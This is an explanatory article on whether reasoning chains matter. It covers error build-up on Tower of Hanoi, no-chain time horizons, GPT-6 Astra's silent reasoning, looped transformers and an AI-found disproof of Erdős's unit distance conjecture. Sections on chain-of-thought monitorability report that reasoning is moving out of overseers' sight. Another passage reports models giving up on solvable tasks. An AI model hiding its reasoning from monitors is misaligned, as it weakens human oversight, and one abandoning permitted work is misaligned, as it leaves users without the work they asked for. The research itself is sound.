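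The models in Apple's data made real mistakes. If they had only stopped early, their lists of moves would have been correct but unfinished. The first wrong move typically came around move 100 with ten discs, and around move 40 or 50 with eight. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) prompted models to solve the puzzle in stages and found that they still had trouble at around eight discs.

Some models did give up, however. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of language models to separate failed Tower of Hanoi attempts in which the model tried and got the answer wrong from those in which it abandoned the task because it judged the solution too long, although every solution fitted within its limits. Giving up accounted for 73% of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% by DeepSeek-R1, but only 11% by the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

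The same tendency may have shortened the chains in Apple's experiment. Apple's team kept only answers in the required format, which would have excluded most outright refusals, so both findings can be true. Igbinedion and colleagues think models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a solution needs. But they asked for each estimate after the model had finished, so giving up may have led to the overestimate. When they trained a model on correct chains that contained no such doubts, giving up fell by more than half.

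Lawsen also found that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. Apple's team had included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. The team has since removed these puzzles, and points out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

This failure is harder to explain than the one on the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 correct moves, almost every time, yet its crossings often went wrong by the fourth move, too early for small slips to have accumulated. This may be partly because a crossing offers several choices at each step, while a rule determines the next move in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few larger crossing puzzles in training. If so, the models' success depended on how familiar a solution was as well as on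 its length, which would support Kambhampati's view that models mostly retrieve.

In the last test, Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models to write a function that prints the solution for 15 discs, instead of listing the 32,767 moves themselves. They were usually right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but the result is plausible because this program is a standard textbook exercise. It is good evidence that the models knew the method but no evidence that they could carry it out, since a computer would run the function.

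### How a small error rate becomes a collapse

As in the earlier example of 100 choices, the chances multiply. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it solves ten discs with probability p^1023. This table gives the results for several values of p:

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
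| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so accuracy can fall from high to almost nothing over a few discs even if the error rate per move stays the same. DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% accuracy at eight discs corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate it would solve nine discs about 3% of the time, or less than once in 25 attempts. So the collapse between eight and nine discs doesn't show that the model had stopped following the algorithm.

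Other details do not fit a constant error rate. Claude's first mistake came after more than 100 moves with ten discs, but before move 50 with twelve. With a constant rate, the first mistake would come at about the same move in both. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model applied its method inconsistently. They also had DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token, and it still failed at eight discs. The model's preferred token was therefore sometimes wrong, so unlucky random picks were not the main cause.

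Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the formula for independent mistakes fits poorly across a range of repetitive tasks. They propose that attention spreads slightly onto irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors build up over a long text until one pushes the network to a wrong token. In a simple case of their model, the accuracy on a task of length c is

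1 − e^(−1/(r c²))

where r measures the noise. If a model is right 98% of the time at some length, this formula gives 62% at twice the length and 22% at four times. Independent mistakes would give 96% and 92%. The new curve stays flat for longer and then drops more steeply.

They tested the full formula, which has one more adjustable number, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves with ten discs and gave the models the binary rule for choosing a disc. They also labelled the discs in random order, so a memorized list of moves would not work. Accuracy still fell as c increased, and it followed the formula's curve well. The good fit shows that a smooth build-up of small errors can produce what looks like a sudden collapse, but it does not prove that attention causes the errors.

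The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy rose and fell erratically with the number of digits. This pattern, which a single accuracy score would have hidden, led Raju and Netrapalli to suspect that the model was using different methods for different lengths. They wrote a new prompt that avoided the word "addition" and made the model split the numbers into digits and work through them in a fixed way. The model's errors then followed the formula's curve.

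### Tests that supply the plan

In Apple's experiment, a model had to know the method, keep track of the discs and write the list of moves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests execution alone with a simpler task. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of many common words a number between −99 and 99. The model then receives a series of words and has to keep a running total of their numbers. The task requires no planning, and almost every model gets the first step right.

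When models had to answer without a reasoning chain, even the best in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Its accuracy on each turn also declined as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the earlier answers in the conversation. The more wrong totals they inserted, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100, even though each turn only required adding a number to the previous total. Much larger ordinary models had the same weakness, which the researchers call self-conditioning.

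Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show this tendency to continue a pattern of errors. Reinforcement learning may have reduced it, or the cause may be that the software removes the reasoning chains of earlier turns, so the model works out each new answer afresh. Deleting the earlier history also helped ordinary models, so the training may not explain all of the improvement.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain, DeepSeek-V3 managed only a few. With reasoning chains, the results were much higher:

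| Model | Steps in one answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If mistakes were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about 99.99% accuracy per step. At that rate, it would solve the ten-disc puzzle 90% of the time, although a move may be harder than an addition. The researchers also acknowledge that the addition task is less sequential than it looks, because numbers can be added in any order.

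Software around a model can make it far more reliable than this. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER prompts the model for one move at a time and includes only what it needs for that move, so earlier text cannot distract it. The software repeats each prompt until one answer is a set number of votes ahead of every other, and it discards answers with warning signs such as a wrong format.

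If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the correct move wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote has a 99% chance of being correct, requiring a three-vote lead for each move gives about a 34% chance of getting through all the moves, and requiring a four-vote lead gives 99%. The method relies on mistakes being random, because voting cannot correct an error that the model makes most of the time.

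Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without reasoning training were good enough. The researchers had divided the task into steps in advance, and the software passed the state from one step to the next, so the model only had to apply a simple rule to a short prompt. *LEAD* (2026) also concludes that models can execute very long tasks stably only when the tasks have been split into parts.

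### Newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's four. They divided each puzzle into levels of difficulty. All six models solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4.

The ranking changed from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-5 Pro failed at level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi, but did best on Checker Jumping and on logic formulas, where it succeeded up to level 6. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved a Rubik's Cube at that level. Most models still struggled with River Crossing, on which the models Apple tested had failed early, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro did much better.

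Utsho and colleagues argue that a model following an algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden drop points to brittle rules of thumb. But they also estimate the chance of success as p^L, where p is the chance of getting each move right and L is the number of moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, L doubles with every disc, so even a method that makes only occasional slips would show a sharp drop. They also counted an answer as a "collapse" if the model did not produce a complete, readable solution within its token budget, so output limits may again explain some of the failures.

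Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's models "starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue", which he attributed to a quirk of training. The article doesn't say what the quirk was, but a tendency to give up on long answers would fit. The difference between the two Claude models shows that giving up can become much rarer from one version to the next. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed, it had usually attempted the answer and made a mistake, so eliminating this tendency is not enough to prevent failures.

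None of the tests described here includes GPT-5.5 or a later model, so they neither confirm nor contradict Bubeck's claim. GPT-5's 2,176 additions make the claim plausible for puzzles of the size Apple used. A convincing test would measure accuracy over many attempts at each number of discs, with shuffled labels and no code execution. Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit Apple's results.

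### Execution and new algorithms

Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose group published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able "to apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not people call it reasoning. Reasoning models have clearly improved by this standard. They evidently use their chains to carry a state from step to step, since the same kinds of model manage only a few steps without a chain. This supports the claim that chains let models carry out more serial steps in practice, even on tasks that a suitable network could in principle do mostly in parallel.

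Tower of Hanoi is poor evidence about whether reasoning models run new algorithms. A model may fail at ten discs because it makes a mistake once in a hundred moves, even though it has learned the algorithm. Solving the puzzle only requires carrying out a method that probably appeared many times in the base model's training data. MAKER made a million moves without a mistake using models with no reasoning training, so even a very long correct run doesn't imply that such training taught a model something new.

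Counting how many attempts the base model needs doesn't help much here either. A base model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time would solve the twelve-disc puzzle less than once in 10¹⁷ attempts, so a trained model that used the same procedure with fewer errors would seem to have a new one. Comparing the two models' next moves from the same correct arrangements would show whether the procedure had changed.

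## Solving hard problems with no written reasoning

Without a reasoning chain, DeepSeek-V3 could keep a running total for only a few additions, while GPT-5 with a chain kept one for more than 2,000. But on many other problems, the newest models reach the right answer without writing anything first. If a model can solve a problem with or without a chain, its method may not depend on the chain.

### Why long computations have to pass through text

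The best-known argument that the chain must matter is in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which has dozens of co-authors from AI companies and research institutes. It starts from the fact that a transformer can pass information from later layers back to earlier ones only by writing a token. For a given number of tokens, the longest paths information can take therefore all run through the chain, and any computation that needs more sequential steps than the layers allow must use the chain.

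From this, Korbak and colleagues derived the externalized reasoning property. For sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain as working memory, and people can by default understand what it writes. The need for working memory follows from the architecture. The claim that people can understand the chain is an observation about habits that models learn from human text in pretraining, and further training could change those habits.

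The argument depends on how many steps a task requires in sequence, which can differ greatly from how hard the task is for a person. Checking whether each of 1,000 numbers is even takes a person several minutes, but a network can check them all at once. Following 1,000 cup swaps takes a series of steps, however many numbers the network processes in parallel. The architecture therefore makes text necessary for some tasks, but a task that looks hard isn't necessarily one of them.

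Korbak and colleagues also distinguish a model's need to write out its reasoning from its tendency to do so. A model may write a long chain for a problem it could have solved in one pass. Researchers have to prevent the model from writing a chain to find out which problems require one.

### Time horizons without a chain

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics, programming, general knowledge and tool use. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

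The researchers summarised each model's results as a 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take on tasks that the model gets right half the time. They calculated it as follows:

1. They estimated how long a person would need for each question with pencil, paper and a calculator.
2. They recorded how often the model answered each question correctly.
3. They fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
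4. They read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

Such a curve can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. If h is 3 minutes and b is 0.5, the model succeeds on 67% of questions that take people 45 seconds, 33% of those that take 12 minutes and 20% of those that take 48 minutes. A horizon of 3 minutes therefore doesn't mean that the model can do everything that takes less than 3 minutes and nothing that takes longer.

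GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. The human times are also partly guesswork. Ward and colleagues had measurements for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. The growth rate stayed roughly the same when they kept only questions with measured times.

The researchers' second measure of difficulty uses reasoning tokens instead of human times. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini attempted each question eight times, and the question's difficulty was the smallest number of reasoning tokens in any successful attempt. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens.

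o3-mini takes 1,500 passes in sequence to write 1,500 tokens, while GPT-5.5 has one pass before it starts its answer. GPT-5.5 is very unlikely to be 1,500 times as deep as o3-mini. So on the questions GPT-5.5 gets right, either much of o3-mini's text was unnecessary or GPT-5.5 needs fewer serial steps, perhaps because it recalls a known result or works on several parts at once. Even the length of the shortest successful chain is therefore a poor measure of how many serial steps a problem needs.

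Across the 14 models, the time horizon doubled about every 373 days. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that it doubled every 182 days on software tasks where models could write a reasoning chain. Over three years, the slower rate gives roughly an 8-fold increase and the faster rate roughly a 65-fold increase. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most of the later gains came from written reasoning.

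This fits the claim that chains supply serial steps, but the comparison is loose. METR's software tasks are a different kind of task from the mostly short questions in the Redwood suite. Also, the 95% interval for the doubling time without a chain is 167 to 691 days, which includes METR's 182 days.

Ward and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on what models can work out without written reasoning, because reasoning models are not usually asked to answer immediately. However, some of the questions test factual recall and require little reasoning.

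### GPT-6 Astra on the same questions

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so much better that the method stopped working properly. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers ran it on 37 of the benchmarks. These are some of its scores without a chain:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about cause and effect | 44% | 100% |
| Series of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1, visual pattern puzzles | 28% | 92% |
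| ARC-AGI-2, a harder version | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen, an arithmetic grid puzzle | 3% | 15% |

With a count from 1 to 500 as filler, the mathematics score rose to about 90%.

A secret reasoning chain is unlikely to explain these results. The researchers' log for the filler experiments shows zero hidden reasoning tokens across 71,000 answers. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, which compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on questions that combine several facts, also reports none. Astra was much better than Sol, but it still got some of the hardest questions wrong, which would be surprising if it were writing out its reasoning somewhere.

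The lookup task comes closest to directly testing serial steps, because each lookup needs the result of the previous one. Astra made no mistakes on series of up to ten lookups, but ten steps is few for a deep network. If all the entries are in the prompt, a network can also combine lookups in pairs, as with the cup swaps, and finish ten in about four rounds.

Sudoku and KenKen often require a player to try a number, follow its consequences and backtrack. Astra improved only modestly on these, as we would expect if such a search needs more steps than one pass allows. But crosswords also stayed hard, and they less obviously require a long sequence of steps, so a shortage of serial steps probably isn't the only obstacle.

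Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, which made the fitted curve nearly flat. The curve crossed 80% at 1 minute but didn't fall to 50% until 2.5 hours, and the data gave no useful upper limit on the horizon. To steady the curve, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The 50% horizon then fell to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. They consider 15 to 40 minutes the most likely range.

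A commenter objected that the upper limit comes from the invented failures. Judging by the real data, the commenter thought that Astra might solve half of new tasks in the 2-to-4-hour range. The commenter preferred to conclude that Astra has no well-defined horizon, or that its horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The researchers replied that adding even one imaginary benchmark of 32-hour tasks lowers the median estimate from 7.2 hours to 1.6 hours. The estimate therefore depends heavily on tasks that nobody has run. The 80% horizon changes less, from 1 minute without the imaginary benchmarks to 1.5 minutes with them.

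Horizons also differ widely between tasks, which a single figure doesn't show. The individual horizons for the sixteen benchmarks with usable estimates ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage from an AI agent's actions. Their median was only 2 to 3 minutes, close to GPT-5.5's overall figure. That median is probably too low for Astra, because it leaves out the benchmarks on which Astra made almost no mistakes.

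Even the lower end of the researchers' range is ahead of the forecast by Ward and colleagues, who extrapolated from models up to GPT-5.5 and predicted about 7 minutes by 2028.

### Forty minutes of mathematics

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release, measured the same ability on mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The highest estimate for the earlier models the institute had tested was about 6 minutes. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than expected.

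Astra's 40 minutes and GPT-5.5's 3 minutes are not directly comparable, so they don't show that Astra is 13 times as capable. The institute tested only mathematics, one of Astra's stronger subjects, while Redwood's figure combines many subjects. The two scales are also based on different people. A problem that takes a strong competitor 40 minutes would take most people much longer, if they could solve it at all, so a minute on the institute's scale represents more difficulty than a minute on Redwood's.

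On the competition mathematics in the Redwood suite, which allows a closer comparison, Astra's horizon was about 24 minutes, with an interval from 17 to 41. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* cites an earlier estimate of 30 minutes by the institute, so the two groups roughly agree about Astra on mathematics despite their different methods. The institute's own comparison, from 6 minutes before to 40 after, better shows how sudden the change was.

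### The link to pretraining

OpenAI's research suggests that this ability comes mainly from a stage before reasoning training. If reasoning training had produced it, we might expect it to grow with the amount of reinforcement learning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-written text. Reasoning without a chain improved with some changes to the architecture and when the base model had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted text better. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could instead increase a model's control over what appears in its chain.

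draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence and also found a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and how well the finished model answers without a chain.

The history of OpenAI's models broadly fits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's published perplexity figures changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. On this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining, including the shift to reasoning models. Perplexity then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, when Astra appeared. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of this curve may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on only a small amount of text.

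A correlation across models cannot fully separate the causes, because newer models often differ in size, data and architecture as well as perplexity. But if perplexity is the main cause, a base model should be able to solve many of these problems before it has learned to write long chains.

### What is known about why Astra writes less

*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes the debate that began when safety researchers noticed that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Astra's ability to solve problems without written reasoning is well established. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Astra's model card includes a review by the UK institute. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said the review found that Astra can solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning.

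The cause is less clear. Many people blamed the architecture because the press reported that part of Astra uses looped layers, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Kahn says looping makes models considerably more efficient, so it may not have been meant to hide the reasoning. Raschka notes that reusing layers does not in itself suppress written reasoning. It adds computation before each token, as extra ordinary layers would, so the model may need fewer written steps. A larger model without loops could also need fewer steps.

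In *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an outside commentator infers from a post by Pachocki that Astra runs its looped layers three or four times, but calls this a guess. The public evidence suggests that better pretraining and changes in architecture both help models reason without a written chain, but it doesn't show how much each contributed in Astra.

### Loops that leave no text

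Some networks can carry results from one pass to the next without turning them into words. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare three ways to run a transformer repeatedly:

- **Written chain.** Each pass adds a token to the text, as in an ordinary reasoning model.
- **Coconut**, short for "chain of continuous thought". The network's final list of numbers becomes the next input directly, without the choice of a token.
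- **Looped transformer.** The lists of numbers at every position go back through the same layers together.

Xu and Sato represent a computation as a graph in which each point is one operation and each link passes a result to a later operation. The graph's size is its number of operations, and its depth is the length of its longest path. They prove that a written chain can carry out the computation in a number of steps proportional to the graph's size. Coconut and looped transformers need only a number of passes proportional to the graph's depth, because they can do all the operations at one level at once.

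Combining 1,024 cup swaps in neighbouring pairs, level by level, takes 1,023 combinations but only 10 levels. A written chain that records every combination needs about 1,023 steps, while a looped network needs about 10 passes through a suitable block of layers, roughly one per level.

To achieve these savings in Xu and Sato's proof, the hidden-state networks have to grow in proportion to the number of operations so that they can hold all the intermediate results. A looped network also recalculates every position on each pass, whereas a network writing a chain reuses stored results. Xu and Sato still consider it fair to compare steps with loops, because modern chips do parallel work efficiently enough that a loop takes about as long as a step.

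They also proved a more general result about the class TC^k, which is like TC0 except that circuit depth may grow in proportion to (log n)^k, where n is the input length. Hidden-state networks with about (log n)^k passes can solve exactly the problems in TC^k, provided their size and precision grow suitably. A written chain with the same number of steps stays within TC^(k−1). For example, a looped network can track the five cups with about log n passes, while a written chain of that length is confined to TC0. The advantage is real only if these classes differ, which no one has proved.

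Written chains have their own advantage on tasks that call for randomness. A model writing a chain picks its tokens at random, so it can estimate a quantity by sampling, such as the number of ways to colour a graph so that linked points differ. Xu and Sato proved that written chains can reliably estimate such quantities in cases where exact counting by their deterministic hidden-state networks is intractable. The advantage comes from the random choices rather than the words, so a hidden-state network that also made random choices might share it.

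In these theorems, the number of passes grows with the input. A network that always loops three or four times is equivalent to a deeper network of fixed depth, so it remains in TC0. It could do more without written reasoning than a network that doesn't loop, but it would still need text for a long enough list of swaps. It could get past TC0 only if it could loop more times when a problem required it.

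Researchers can test the effect of loops more directly in open models. According to *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), the Ouro family combines strong reasoning with an adjustable number of loops. Most other open looped models are base models. Researchers can vary the number of loops in Ouro and measure how much the model still needs its reasoning chain, which outsiders cannot do with Astra.

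### Consequences for the three meanings

The measurements change which problems the "more serial steps" explanation can apply to. If Astra solves a mathematics problem without a chain, a chain on the same problem cannot be supplying steps that the network lacked, and may only make the answer more reliable. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues wrote that language models could do sophisticated multi-step reasoning only with a chain. That statement is out of date given Astra's scores, but the argument about the longest routes through a transformer still holds.

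Astra still benefits from keeping its earlier reasoning on long interactive tasks. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model had to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning state between requests. The second set-up also condensed long conversations, which may explain part of the gain. Astra recorded the rules in its own compact shorthand, which suggests that it still used text to carry information forward, though perhaps in fewer words.

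The evidence on a "new procedure" is weaker, because an immediate answer leaves no record of how the model found it. Astra might recall a similar problem, combine several rules of thumb or carry out the steps of a textbook method in its layers. The written chain for the same problem may describe a different method. Researchers who compare only the chains of a base model and a reasoning model could therefore conclude that training taught a procedure that the base model already runs silently, or miss one that the model no longer writes out after training. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw written steps disappear in this way in a small network, which learned through reinforcement learning to merge two written replacements into one.

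Astra may well contain a "new internal mechanism" that GPT-5.5 lacks, since its scores rose sharply on lookups and visual puzzles. But in this sense a mechanism is new only if reasoning training added it to the starting model, and comparing Astra with GPT-5.5 can't test that because they are different networks. OpenAI's findings make pretraining and architecture the likelier sources of any such mechanism. There is no measurement of how well Astra's base model answers the same questions without a chain. If it does nearly as well as the finished model, the mechanism was there before reasoning training began.

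## New proofs and algorithms produced by reasoning models

Most test questions already have written answers, so a high score may partly reflect recall. Open problems avoid this weakness, provided nobody has already solved them. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had instead found existing papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

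Since then, models have solved many problems that really were open. In *Open No More*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) describes 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, which solve 372 major open problems. A model can't have recalled an answer that nobody had, but it could have reached the answer by a procedure that its base model already had. Two results from 2026 show how hard it is to tell whether a model used a new procedure.

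### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by choosing the grid's spacing carefully. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances 1.

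Multiplying 65, which is 5 × 13, by another suitable prime, 17, doubles the number of neighbours to 32, but also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to be larger. On balance, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. This is only slightly faster than n, because the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and most experts agreed. The best upper limit, proved in 1984, is of the order of n^(4/3).

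In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. It proved that for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training in mathematics and no added software to search through proof strategies. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems.

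The proof generalises Erdős's grid. Each grid point corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These numbers belong to a number field, which extends the ordinary fractions with solutions to equations. Among these numbers, 5 factorises into (2 + i)(2 − i), and such factors produce the repeated distances. In a larger field, a suitable prime can split into many more factors. Erdős used more and more primes in one fixed field, while the model's proof uses a fixed set of primes in larger and larger fields.

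For a field of size f (half its degree, a measure of how much it adds to the fractions), the construction gives at most A^f points and at least about B^f pairs. If A were 100 and B were 110, n points would have at least about n^1.02 pairs, however large f became. The difficulty is keeping B above A as the fields grow. The model did this with class field towers, which are infinite sequences of ever larger number fields in which the relevant quantities stay small enough. Number theorists already knew these towers well but were surprised that they had consequences for distances in a plane.

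### What people did

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and nine of them wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). According to the paper, the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the presentation using Codex, another OpenAI model. The mathematicians shortened the argument. One of them, Will Sawin, noticed that a single fixed prime is enough and showed that δ can be 0.014, whereas the model had given no value.

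A computer has also checked the proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. This version relies on two older theorems without proving them. The check confirms that the argument is right but doesn't show how the model found it.

The main public evidence is what OpenAI calls an abridged version of the reasoning chain. Quanta Magazine describes it as a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced with Codex.

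The companion paper by Alon and colleagues quotes the model's remark that extreme arrangements might need algebraic numbers of enormous complexity and that this could be a source of counterexamples. The model then wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Arul Shankar, one of the nine, reports there that the model spent most of the chain looking for a counterexample and went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics. It then worked out the proof methodically, starting with a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that".

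The model explored many dead ends before it settled on a plan. It is harder to tell how it checked its work. The finished proof was valid, so the model either made few serious mistakes or corrected them, but a summary that leaves out failed calculations would look the same in both cases.

### Bubeck's reading

Sébastien Bubeck says that the model reasons as a person would and that its reasoning chain shows this. When Quanta Magazine asked whether a tool such as Lean had verified the model's results along the way, he replied that anyone could look at the released chain, and that people don't use Lean when they reason.

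The released text is weak evidence for this. Two people and another model rewrote it, so some of its clarity may come from them. Even an unedited chain would tend to sound human because the model learned from human writing. The networks trained on traces from the wrong maze also wrote text that read like a search but was unrelated to the maze they were given.

Shankar's account of a long search followed by methodical work is better evidence, because the order of events is harder to explain as style. The account resembles how mathematicians describe their own work, except that the model spent most of its effort trying to disprove the conjecture, an approach people had neglected. In the companion paper, Bloom judges that most human effort went into trying to prove it, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers admits that he never thought of disproving it.

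Even if Bubeck is right, that doesn't imply that the reasoning model used a new procedure. The base model learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics, so it may well have been able to use the same techniques.

### The retrieval hypothesis

Subbarao Kambhampati thinks a reasoning model retrieves approximately from its training text. On this view, the chain prompts the retrieval, much as a person might mumble to jog their memory, and its exact words hardly matter. He thinks the model stitches together pieces that look like reasoning, and someone or something can then verify the result. He rejects the idea that the chain describes the steps of a solution as the model works them out. He told Quanta Magazine that, given how developers train language models, describing the reasoning before giving the solution would be much harder than guessing the solution.

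Most components of the unit distance proof were already in the literature. Victor Wang, another of the nine mathematicians, thinks the chain indicates that the model drew on papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna about class field towers. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work.

The model seems to have known the technique but worked out for itself how to make it fit. In its original proof, t is the number of fixed primes and ℓ is the number of primes used to build the tower. The proof needs t to be large enough for a gain of about 2^t to outweigh a cost that depends on ℓ. The model let t grow with the square of ℓ. Doubling ℓ then quadruples the exponent of the gain but only slightly more than doubles the exponent of the cost, so the gain eventually exceeds the cost. Alon and colleagues call this "unnecessarily subtle", because a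 stronger result based on the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna allows t to be arbitrarily large for a fixed ℓ. If the model had retrieved that result, it wouldn't have needed the calculation.

Guessing is also a poor explanation here. A model can guess that a conjecture is false, or that the answer to an exam question is 73, but it can't guess a long proof in which every step has to hold. OpenAI's description implies that no outside tool was checking the work. If so, the model itself had to reject most of the combinations that didn't fit.

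If choosing known techniques, adapting them and balancing their trade-offs is still approximate retrieval, as Kambhampati could argue, then most mathematicians do approximate retrieval too. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, suspects that 99% of all theorems use mathematics that is already known. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, believes that the P versus NP problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, but has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

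The claim that the words in a reasoning chain hardly matter is easier to test. On competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 gained far more from a real chain than from counting, so the words mattered there. But nobody outside OpenAI can replace or delete parts of the unit distance chain to see whether the proof depended on them.

### How many hints the proof needed

Gowers suggests a way to measure how far a proof is from what experts can already do. The idea is to find the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take up k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly

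2^k + t

because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. With 10 bits there are about a thousand, and with 40 bits about a trillion, as in the earlier example of twelve one-in-ten choices.

The first hint for the unit distance problem would be to look for a counterexample. This is only one bit of information, though Gowers would count it as more because it goes against what experts believed. The natural next step is to generalise Erdős's grid to other number fields. Sawin proposed a further hint, to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small, but doubted that it would reduce the rest to an exercise.

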